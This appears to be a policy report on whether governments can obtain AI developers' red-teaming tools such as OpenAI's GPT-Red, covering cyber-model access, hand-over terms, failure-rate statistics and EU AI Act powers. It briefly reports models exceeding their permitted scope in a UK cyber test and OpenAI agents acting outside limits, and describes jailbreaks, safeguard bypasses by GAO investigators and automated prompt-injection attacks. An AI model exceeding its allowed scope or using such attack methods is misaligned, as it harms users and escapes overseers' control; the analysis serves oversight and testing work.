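The other companies were vaguer. *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests*, a Reuters summary of the agreements by Rozen and Godoy, quotes a Google DeepMind spokesperson promising access to the company's "proprietary models" and data. That data could be a collection of attacks or something more routine. xAI did not immediately reply to Reuters.

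### Cyber models for government agencies

Since April 2026, government agencies have also been able to apply for access to AI models that specialise in finding and exploiting software flaws. Whether these count as red-teaming tools depends on how they are used. An agency that uses such a model to secure its own network is just a customer. If it used the model to search for holes in an AI company's systems, it would be using a red-teaming tool. This might work, because two of the flaws in the ChatGPT Agent chain were ordinary software flaws.

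The cyber models also refuse requests much less often than ordinary ones. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reported on an internal OpenAI test of requests for help with advanced hacking tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests, and OpenAI's previous cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model on which OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards.

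When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, it was discussing the model with US agencies but not offering it to them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that a week later the company demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 federal staff who work on cyber defence. OpenAI was also starting to brief members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that they could go through vetting and sign up. The article cites an unnamed source for the claim that government applicants faced the same vetting as commercial customers, and it does not establish that any ally later got access.

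*OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, CNN) reports that OpenAI soon widened the offer to vetted bodies at every level of American government. Staff from the Pentagon, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security had tried the company's latest model at a workshop. By June, OpenAI also claimed partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Britain and New Zealand are not on that list, though OpenAI may have separate arrangements with them, and a "partnership" may not include use of the cyber models.

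The terms for these models are much clearer than those for the 2025 safeguard tests, probably because OpenAI is selling them. Its Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models. Shivam lists the conditions as identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. In September, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced a 27-month agreement with the US government's purchasing agency, running to the end of 2028. Every verified federal, state, local or tribal body will get Daybreak Blue at half the usual price and can request Daybreak Red at the standard price for work that includes red teaming.

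The difference between the two access levels matters more than the discount. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of the advanced hacking requests through Daybreak Blue, barely more than it did for the general public. Daybreak Blue, the level every government body will get, is therefore of little use for simulating a serious attack, at least if newer models behave similarly. There seems to be no public list of government bodies with Daybreak Red.

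OpenAI's newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, is even more restricted. OpenAI rated it "Critical", the top level on its cyber-risk scale, and in November released it first to a limited group of Daybreak Red customers. It planned to include all of them within weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) describes tighter identity checks, extra monitoring and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI during risky work. OpenAI would therefore be monitoring any authority that used the model to test OpenAI's own products.

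Sometimes the government tests the cyber model itself. In May, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote on LinkedIn that the company was working with CAISI to test GPT-5.5-Cyber, as Rozen and Godoy reported. CAISI's role was to examine the model, while other agencies were being invited to use it.

Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos, offering it to around 40 companies and organisations, including at least two in the federal government. The NSA was testing the model even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards. Axios does not make clear whether the NSA was studying the model's dangers or trying it out for its own work.

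The two companies defend their policies very differently. Gold reports that Anthropic wants a slower rollout to avoid speeding up an arms race with hackers. OpenAI's head of national security policy told her that the company should not be the "sole determinants" of who gets its tools. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI criticised restricting advanced cyber capabilities to a very small group of approved partners.

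In practice, the two companies' approaches differ less than this suggests. OpenAI lets far more organisations apply, which makes a real difference to a small town's water company. But it still vets every applicant and gave its most dangerous cyber model to a select few first. A government body that wants either company's best cyber model needs that company's permission.

British government testers may also need Washington's approval. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. Earlier that month, Anthropic took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Read literally, such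 an order would also block British government testers, although there may have been exceptions.

UK AISI's position became less certain in the autumn. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

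### Tools that governments build and keep

Governments also have their own attack tools and are secretive about them too. UK AISI, for example, used a custom algorithm to attack a chatbot in front of New York Times reporters. The newspaper did not describe how the algorithm chose its prompts, and it agreed to withhold the chatbot's name.

According to Anthropic's account of the 2025 tests, government testers had built an automated system that improves an attack step by step, and had recently used it to turn a fairly weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic does not specify whether the system belonged to UK AISI or CAISI, or whether it was an early version of the algorithm that the reporters saw. But at least one of the institutes had an automated attacker almost a year before OpenAI announced GPT-Red, which weakens the argument that these institutes need a developer's attack model to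 test anything properly. GPT-Red may be far better than the government's system, but no published test compares them.

Anthropic received the finished jailbreak and used it to improve its safeguards, but it does not mention receiving the system that produced it. The institutes probably kept that system to themselves, much as OpenAI reported the flaws to the vending machine's operators but kept the system that found them. They have a good reason to keep it, because a developer with a copy could train against it until it no longer found anything.

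In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without help from the developers. They tried to get the chatbots to help plan attacks, two with an explosive device and two on the electricity grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported that they got past the safeguards on all four and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. The GAO withheld the prompts and methods. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), it feared that publishing them would help others repeat the experiment.

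Covert testing shows what an ordinary customer could get, which privileged access can obscure, but it has limits. The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results should not be used to compare the four chatbots. On two platforms, parts of the investigators' chat histories disappeared, and the GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or a fault was responsible. UK AISI could probably have answered that question for OpenAI's products in 2025, because it could read the monitor's notes.

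The companies objected to parts of the report. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and the GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. OpenAI therefore had those requests, either from the GAO or from its own records. The public has neither the requests nor an independent check of the rerun.

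Governments may also keep the standards behind their tests private. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI but was not releasing it publicly. The sharing announced between allied governments is mostly of knowledge. The Australian Government says its agreement with Britain aims to exchange information, expertise and good testing practice, do joint research and support an international network of testing bodies, but it does not list tools among these aims.

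### Has any government received GPT-Red?

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI has given GPT-Red to a government. OpenAI describes its automated red-teaming models as "internal-only" in its post on the tool, and neither that post nor the article in MIT Technology Review mentions a government recipient. No government seems to have said that it has used GPT-Red.

This omission is some evidence that OpenAI had not handed over GPT-Red by July 2026. OpenAI was keen to advertise its work with both institutes in 2025, and an endorsement from UK AISI would have answered the complaint that nobody outside the company can check GPT-Red's results, so OpenAI would probably have mentioned a hand-over.

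The evidence about the months since is much weaker. OpenAI's account of the 2025 safeguard tests appeared four months after they started, so a hand-over in autumn 2026 could easily still be unannounced. UK AISI's use of Petri became public through one sentence in a launch announcement. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, UK AISI keeps much of its own private, and an intelligence agency would have no reason to publicise such a loan. OpenAI could also have shared a batch of GPT-Red's attacks, or run the tool at an institute's request, without handing over the tool itself.

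The record also varies by company, from most detailed for OpenAI and Anthropic to thin for Microsoft and Google DeepMind and almost blank for xAI. There seems to be no comparable account of companies giving testing tools to the European AI Office, although it is the only body of this kind with legal powers over them. Even in the well-documented cases, we know what the developers chose to list but very little about what the institutes asked for and did not get.

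## How does a hand-over work, and what does it let an authority check?

There seems to be no published contract for lending a red-teaming tool to a government, so the best guide to how a hand-over works is the paperwork for giving governments access to models. It covers the legal form of the agreement, which versions of a model testers receive and how they report their findings. It contains little about who may use the equipment or what the developer logs, and nothing about returning it, so most of what follows on those points is inference.

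### The agreement and its scope

A hand-over could rest on any of three legal instruments. A *memorandum of understanding* records what two parties intend to do and usually binds neither. A *confidentiality agreement* is a contract not to disclose what the other side reveals. A *cooperative research and development agreement*, or CRADA, is a contract for joint research between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner.

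Britain's science department, DSIT, has published two memoranda in full. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company will give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) commits OpenAI only to cooperation that "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

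Neither memorandum is legally binding, and neither mentions testing tools. The Google DeepMind memorandum's rules on handling data concern privacy law and personal data, so they would not protect the weights of an attack model. Both memoranda allow separate binding agreements, and a developer's lawyers would almost certainly insist on one before the developer handed over anything like GPT-Red.

Google DeepMind and UK AISI also have a research memorandum. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions shared access to data and ideas, and Google DeepMind (2025) adds its proprietary models. That wording could cover a collection of attacks, but the first topics they announced were monitoring models' reasoning and studying AI's effects on the economy, so attack tools are probably not a priority.

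The text of CAISI's agreements with developers does not seem to be public. NIST describes the agreements as flexible and reports that CAISI and its earlier partners renegotiated theirs to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives. A developer that lent CAISI a tool therefore couldn't be sure the terms would stay the same if policy changed.

The agreement should also set the scope, meaning which systems the authority may attack and for what purpose. Written limits are not always enough. In a cyber test that began in July 2026, UK AISI gave models live internet access so they could download tools as a human hacker would. Its instructions named the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits. OpenAI reports that models went beyond the scope in 19 cases, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

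Developers can build some limits into the tool. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that a researcher sets. With GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues relied partly on separate checks to reject attacks that broke the rules. An authority with its own copy of GPT-Red would have to rebuild those checks, or could decide to leave them out.

### Where the tool runs

The published examples mostly concern hosted access. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways OpenAI gave outside testers access to its models. Testers could connect their own programs to a model, use the ordinary product, or work on a special platform that showed several replies side by side. None of these required them to hold the weights.

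The version of the model matters as much as the connection. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testing a model without safeguards does not show how safe the finished product will be. Testing the released product does, but only after customers have it. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and NIST reports that developers frequently supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards.

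NIST also says that its agreements support testing in classified environments. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so this probably means installing some models on government-approved machines. If so, it is the closest precedent for giving an authority a copy of an attack model, although the government might not have sole control of those machines.

The table compares three possible forms of access to an attack model. No developer seems to have published such a comparison, so this one is inferred from where the model's weights would be in each case.

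| Form of access | What the authority can do | What the developer can observe | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Attack any target that the developer's system can reach, within the developer's limits | Every prompt, target and result, unless the agreement restricts logging | Any attacks already produced, plus a stolen login that the developer can cancel |
| Supervised use at the developer's offices | Examine settings and intermediate results, but only during visits | The same, plus which staff came and what they looked at | Mainly notes and remembered methods |
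| A copy on the authority's machines | Run, alter or retrain the tool, and attack targets in secret | Only what the authority reports | The whole tool, permanently |

Losing a copy of GPT-Red would be exceptionally damaging because OpenAI built it from the weights of GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues mixed ordinary tasks into its training to keep it good at things like coding and following instructions. A thief would therefore get a general-purpose frontier model as well as a specialist attacker. OpenAI sells the use of GPT-5.5 but keeps the weights, so lending a government a copy of GPT-Red would give it something no ordinary customer gets.

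A copy of GPT-Red might also be of limited use to an authority. While GPT-Red practises on a target, OpenAI's software often shows it how likely the target was to produce each piece of its reply. An authority would need that software and similarly detailed access to every model it wanted to attack. A normal customer account with another AI company would probably not provide that access. The authority would also need enough computing power to run a frontier model, which a small office may not have.

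Hosted access therefore looks like the sensible default for an attack model. Giving the authority a copy would need a special justification, such as testing a classified system that the developer must not see. A copy is easier to justify for a harness or a small set of questions, because it costs little to run and the developer loses much less if it leaks.

NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing across organisations, to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential. In principle, an authority could eventually run its secret attacks on a developer's secret model without either side seeing what the other had contributed. The announcement described planned research, so it is too early to know whether this works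 for an attacker that needs thousands of exchanges with its target.

### Users, logs and reports

An agreement to share a tool could name an institution or list the individuals who may use it. OpenAI checks the identity of people who use its cyber models, but the staff involved in government testing can change. NIST reports that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* also provides for exchanges of expert staff between the American and British institutes. A developer that lends a tool to CAISI should therefore ask whether staff from other agencies or visiting staff from the British institute may use it. A list of names would settle the question, though there seems to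 be no public example of one.

Logging is harder to agree on. OpenAI has not said what it recorded of UK AISI's work in 2025, but it knew that developing the later attacks had triggered many moderation flags, so it or UK AISI must have recorded at least those. A developer that lends a dangerous tool has good reason to want complete logs, which would help it spot misuse and trace a leak. But they would also show the developer how the authority tests its models. If the authority used GPT-Red on another company's model, OpenAI's logs would contain working attacks on a competitor's model. The organisers of the Gray Swan contest took care not to give any company such attacks.

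As a compromise, the developer could log who used the tool, when and how heavily, while the authority kept the contents of each session and opened them only after an incident. This would work best if the authority used the tool under supervision or received a copy. With hosted access, the developer runs the computers, so the authority would largely have to trust the developer not to read the sessions.

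Reporting is the best documented step. In the July 2026 cyber test, UK AISI told OpenAI about the breaches of scope nine days after the test began. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI usually asks outside red-teamers for the prompt and the reply, the type of problem, a severity rating and an explanation of the rating. This format would also suit attacks found with a borrowed tool, but it does not specify who should be told first about a flaw in a third company's model. The affected company probably should be, and the tool's owner may not need to be told at all.

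Authorities already share findings with each other. According to NIST, the American institute planned in 2024 to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. The two institutes also partnered on the later work on both companies' security. None of these documents gives either institute permission to pass on a developer's tool, and a confidentiality agreement would normally forbid it. It is less clear whether an institute may share the attacks a tool produces, because a report containing 50 working attacks is both a finding and a small attack dataset. The agreement should therefore specify which parts an ally may see.

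No public document covers the last step, returning or deleting what was shared. The memorandum with Google DeepMind expires after 36 months but has no clause on what then happens to shared material, and the one with OpenAI has no end date. A developer can end hosted access by closing the accounts. If it has provided a copy, it can ask the authority for a signed statement that the copy has been deleted, but it can't check every backup. The authority needs to keep enough evidence to defend its findings, so a reasonable contract might require it to delete the tool but let it keep a protected record of the attacks it ran and the replies it received.

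### A worked example: checking a failure rate of 0.05%

Suppose UK AISI gets hosted access to GPT-Red and wants to check OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% (1 in 2,000) of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

If the true failure rate is *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. The institute would therefore need about 3 ÷ 0.0005 = 6,000 attempts without failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than 0.05%.

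A true claim would usually fail this test. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.05% would fail three times on average in 6,000 attempts, and would have only a 5% chance of no failures. To check only whether OpenAI's figure was plausible, UK AISI could run the same 6,000 attempts and count the failures. Seven or more would be good evidence against the claim, since that would happen only about 3% of the time if the claim were true.

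Grading errors matter a lot at such low failure rates. If an automated judge wrongly recorded a successful attack once in every 1,000 attempts, it would add about six false failures to the three real ones. Staff would need to read every apparent failure, which is manageable, and a sample of the other attempts, in case the judge had missed some failures. They would also need to match OpenAI's settings. Wallace and colleagues ran their direct-injection benchmarks on the model in its production setup, with a high level of reasoning, and the model might do worse with less reasoning.

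Even if the figure is right, it is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. At a failure rate of 0.05%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. After 10,000 attempts, it is more than 99%. An attacker could easily make that many attempts with a script, unless the developer noticed and closed the account.

But real attempts are not independent, which affects both the test and the risk. Suppose UK AISI's 6,000 attempts were 60 attacks repeated 100 times each, and each attack either always worked or never did. The institute would then have only 60 independent results. If none of the attacks worked, the upper bound on the share of such attacks that work would be 3/60, or 5%, which is 100 times higher than the limit the institute set out to check.

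An average failure rate also doesn't show where the failures are. A rate of 0.05% could mean that every scenario fails once in 2,000 attempts, or that one scenario in 2,000 fails every time. If the failures are all in one scenario, an attacker who picks a scenario at random and tries it 1,000 times will almost certainly never succeed, but one who knows the weak scenario will succeed on the first try. UK AISI should therefore ask for results by scenario as well as the average.

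Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker with a fixed number of tries did better when it could see each result before making the next attempt. In one example, GPT-Red worked out a secret four-digit PIN by narrowing the possibilities with each question. Guessing PINs one by one would take about 5,000 tries on average, but halving the possibilities each time takes at most 14. The 39% figure could therefore be far too low for a skilled attacker.

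The rate also depends on who is attacking and how. GPT-Red did much better with indirect injections in the Gray Swan scenarios, where its success rate against GPT-5.6 was just under 4%. At 4% per attempt, an attacker would need only 17 independent attempts to have an even chance of success. An inexperienced person might do much worse than GPT-Red, while an expert might find a type of attack that GPT-Red has never tried. The claim that GPT-5.6 fails 0.05% of the time is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attacker, the type of attack and the number of attempts.

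The figure may also become outdated quickly. OpenAI claims that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. If UK AISI spent six months negotiating access to GPT-Red, it might then be checking a claim about a model that many customers had stopped using.

### The independence problem

Rerunning OpenAI's test would show whether the company had reported its result correctly. It would reveal much less about whether GPT-5.6 is secure, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and the model may have learned to recognise GPT-Red's style. Suppose the school trained its chatbot on tricks one teacher invented, then asked the same teacher to test it. A good result might only mean that the chatbot recognised her style, and a pupil with different ideas could still get the answers.

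OpenAI's tests of direct injections are open to this objection. Wallace and colleagues used six benchmarks, and five of them consist of new attacks by GPT-Red. Only Tensor Trust, whose attacks come from an online game, was made outside the company. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all six, which is encouraging, but one outside benchmark is limited evidence.

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 although OpenAI had already trained that model against weaker predecessors of GPT-Red, which shows why other attackers are needed. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked even when the model was acting as an agent over several turns. GPT-Red has had less training on both jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. The case is an imperfect test of the independence problem, because most of OpenAI's automated attacks were prompt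 injections, while the institute was attacking safeguards against cyber misuse. But it shows that an authority's own staff can find serious failures in areas that a developer's tool covers poorly.

The problem would also distort comparisons between companies. If an authority used GPT-Red to rank models, GPT-5.6 would have an advantage over competitors that had never trained against it. The ranking could also have some bias in the other direction, because GPT-Red developed its methods by attacking OpenAI's models. The authority should not publish such a ranking as a fair measure of security.

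OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on *held-out attacks*, which the model had not seen in training. However, GPT-Red wrote most of them, and it had also written attacks used in training. The human attacks from the Gray Swan contest were more independent, but the people who wrote them were attacking older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

An authority could make better held-out attacks by supplying its own ideas to the borrowed tool. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a human invented and asks it to find all the variations. UK AISI could do the same with an unpublished method and quickly get a large set of attacks that didn't start from OpenAI's ideas. But if OpenAI hosted the tool and kept full logs, it could see the attacks and train the next model on them. To keep the attacks secret, the authority would need restricted logging or its own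 copy of the tool, which again raises the dispute over logs and the damage a leak could do.

Held-out attacks also stop being a fair test once an authority reports them, because a responsible developer will train against them. The authority could report some attacks and keep similar ones back to see whether the fix works more generally. This would give a better measurement, but it would leave the developer unaware of some working attacks for a while. For a severe flaw in a widely used product, reporting everything at once is probably the better choice, even though it spoils the test.

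The other reply is that an authority should attack the model with its own tools. This makes the test independent, but a clean result means little if the tool is weak. UK AISI could gauge its tool's strength by first trying it on GPT-5.1, which GPT-Red broke in 84% of the contest scenarios. If the institute's tool succeeded in only 10% of them, its failure to break GPT-5.6 would be very weak evidence that GPT-5.6 is robust. A small office might also have no comparable tool of its own, so a borrowed GPT-Red may still be the strongest attacker available to it.

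An authority's own tools also can't confirm the 0.05% figure, because a different attacker will produce a different rate. If an authority has time either to rerun GPT-Red or to run its own attacks, but not both, it should probably run its own, provided that they work reasonably well on older models. Rerunning GPT-Red would mostly check whether OpenAI calculated the figure correctly and reported it honestly, and GPT-5.6's customers face more risk from attackers who use other methods.

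## Can an authority demand a red-teaming tool?

An authority probably cannot demand a red-teaming tool, although one could argue that European law allows it. A law could require a developer to describe how it tests its models, to give an authority access to a model, or to hand over the testing tool itself. In the school example, an inspector might ask to see the teachers' notes on how they tested the chatbot, to use the chatbot, or to borrow a program that the teachers wrote to trick it. The EU AI Act clearly creates the first two duties. California's and New York's laws mainly create the first, and UK AISI has no power to enforce any of the three.

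### The duty to describe testing

The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists adversarial testing among the duties of their developers. Annex XI also requires these developers to keep a detailed description of any red-teaming. OpenAI should therefore have a written account of how it used GPT-Red on GPT-5.6, and the Commission can ask to see it.

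Beyond the standard paperwork, *Article 91* of the Act also lets the European Commission request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a developer is complying. If the Commission doubted OpenAI's 0.05% figure, it could probably ask for the results by scenario, the grading rules and a sample of the attacks. These would help it find grading errors or a single weak scenario without running GPT-Red.

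It is less clear whether "information" could include the attack model. A model's weights are literally information, since they are a file of numbers, but the Act covers access to models and source code in a separate article. That article would be largely unnecessary if the Commission could obtain them with an information request. Article 91 therefore looks like a good way to obtain attack datasets and test results, but a poor way to obtain GPT-Red.

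The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company what it has found and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

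Most leading developers have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out in more detail how to comply. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must give the AI Office a safety and security report before putting a model on the market. Signing is attractive because regulators will assume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act, as CSET points out.

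The Code could also indirectly require developers to have good tools, though that would not oblige them to lend those tools to anyone. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to using at least state-of-the-art measures in many cases. If automated attackers become standard, a developer that tests only with a fixed list of old jailbreaks may have trouble showing that it meets this commitment.

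### The duty to give access to a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. It may do so to check compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may then request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program use another. Refusing access can lead to the same fines as refusing information.

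The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The access may include a model's weights, the computers that host it and the ability to change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, if it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

A reduced-refusal version of GPT-5.6 would probably fall within these rules, since it is a version of the model under evaluation. The Code supports this reading. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must normally have independent outsiders evaluate their models and give those evaluators adequate access, which can include the versions with the fewest safety measures. A signatory is excused if its model is demonstrably as safe as one already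 assessed, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The Commission may also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's evaluation. This would largely settle the dispute over logs in the Commission's favour, although it might struggle to confirm that the developer had complied. A voluntary tester such as UK AISI has to negotiate for the same protection.

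### Could "technical means and tools" include GPT-Red?

The case for including a red-teaming tool starts with the wording of Article 92, which mentions "tools" and gives source code as an example. Source code is something a developer hands over, not merely a connection to a model. The implementing rules also bar developers from imposing constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission could argue that an evaluator without GPT-Red has less access than OpenAI's own staff, who examine GPT-5.6 by attacking it with that tool. This argument would be strongest if the evaluation were meant to check the quality of OpenAI's adversarial testing.

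The case against allowing such a demand is that the Commission may request access only to the model, and the tools are just a means of getting that access. The implementing rules fit this interpretation. They require the developer to give access to the necessary "elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned", and GPT-Red is not an element of GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI used its attacks to train the model. Article 101 likewise provides fines for withholding access to a model but does not mention testing tools. If the implementing rules seemed to go further, OpenAI could object that they cannot extend the Commission's powers under the Act.

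The narrower interpretation is more convincing: a developer must give the Commission access to the model under evaluation, but not to the tools the developer used to test it. The Commission can bring its own attack model, so withholding GPT-Red does not stop it from evaluating GPT-5.6. No court appears to have ruled on the question, and a developer could refuse a demand for its tool and challenge any fine that followed.

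The Commission could also argue that GPT-Red is itself the "model concerned". OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5 and kept it good at ordinary tasks, so it may well count as a general-purpose model. But the Act mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market, and OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally. The Commission would have to argue that GPT-Red is a modified version of a product already on sale, which seems implausible.

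The Act applies much more easily to some of the six kinds of tool than to others. The table is an interpretation of the legal texts, since the Commission does not seem to have published a position on any of these tools.

| Tool | Best route under the AI Act | Chance that a demand would stand |
|---|---|---|
| Attack model | Article 92, if "tools" includes testing tools | Low |
| Attack dataset | Article 91, as information needed to assess compliance | Fairly good |
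| Test suite with hazardous content | Article 91, for the questions and results | Fairly good |
| Test environment | Article 91 for a description, Article 92 for a working copy | Good for the description, doubtful for the copy |
| Reduced-refusal model | Article 92, as a version of the model | Good, if the developer already has one |
| Safeguard prototypes and monitors | Article 92, if they are part of the model or of employees' access to it | Uncertain |

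The Commission could probably also demand the detailed connection that an attack model like GPT-Red uses to practice against a target model. This demand fits Article 92 much better than a demand for GPT-Red itself, because the connection is a form of access to the target model. If the Commission had that connection and a competent attack model of its own, it would have less need for OpenAI's.

### Inspections of AI products

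A newer law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the AI Office stronger powers over finished products. Under it, the office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which should include ChatGPT. Its inspectors may enter the company's premises in the EU, examine data and take copies. They can also order the company to keep relevant records and explain how its system works.

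From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of people without their consent, unless the company has adequate safeguards. A developer's own red-teaming results would be good evidence of whether its safeguards were adequate, so an inspector might have grounds to copy those results, along with the attacks that succeeded.

But these powers are for enforcing the rules on AI systems. Duties that apply to the underlying model, such as adversarial testing for systemic risk, fall under Articles 91 and 92, which do not provide for office searches. The inspection powers also apply only within the EU. If OpenAI kept GPT-Red only on computers in the United States, inspectors in its Dublin office would find no copy to take.

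### What the Commission must keep secret

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code. The Commission must request only what is strictly necessary, secure what it receives and delete the data when it no longer needs them. The deletion rule is firmer than anything in Britain's published memoranda with developers. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds public and national security to the interests that officials should protect. Confidentiality limits what the Commission may do with material, but a developer cannot refuse a valid request merely because the answer is secret.

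The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, under the same secrecy rules. When it judges whether an expert is independent, it has to consider any contract with a developer during at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but could rule out many of the best candidates, because people who are good at attacking AI models often do paid work for the companies that make them.

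Secrecy would be harder to maintain if the Commission used one company's tool against another. Suppose it borrowed GPT-Red from OpenAI, used it to break a competitor's model and began proceedings that could lead to a fine. The competitor would have a right to see the evidence. Under the implementing rules, a few named outside lawyers and technical experts acting for the competitor could normally read the unredacted documents, but could not share them with the company. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if disclosure would do too much harm. OpenAI would still have good reason to ask about disclosure before lending the Commission anything.

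### How the Commission has used its powers

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so Mätzler's date is more likely unless there were two rounds of requests.

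Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security, monitoring and independent external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab 48 instead links the figure of more than 30 to safety measures, and may have merged the two sets. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not mean that the Commission suspects a company of breaking the law.

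Each request was titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company's lawyers. Under the EU's rules for AI *systems*, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91, which covers *models*, has no such exception, and a developer that ignored the request would risk a fine.

The Commission's language became tougher in September, after OpenAI's agents acted outside their permitted limits. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a spokesman who warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In practice, the Commission still prefers to talk first. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where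 discussions are not enough.

There seems to be no public record of the Commission using Article 92 to demand access to a model, let alone a testing tool. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. It would have less reason to build these environments if it expected to borrow the developers' equipment.

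### State laws and the White House Accord

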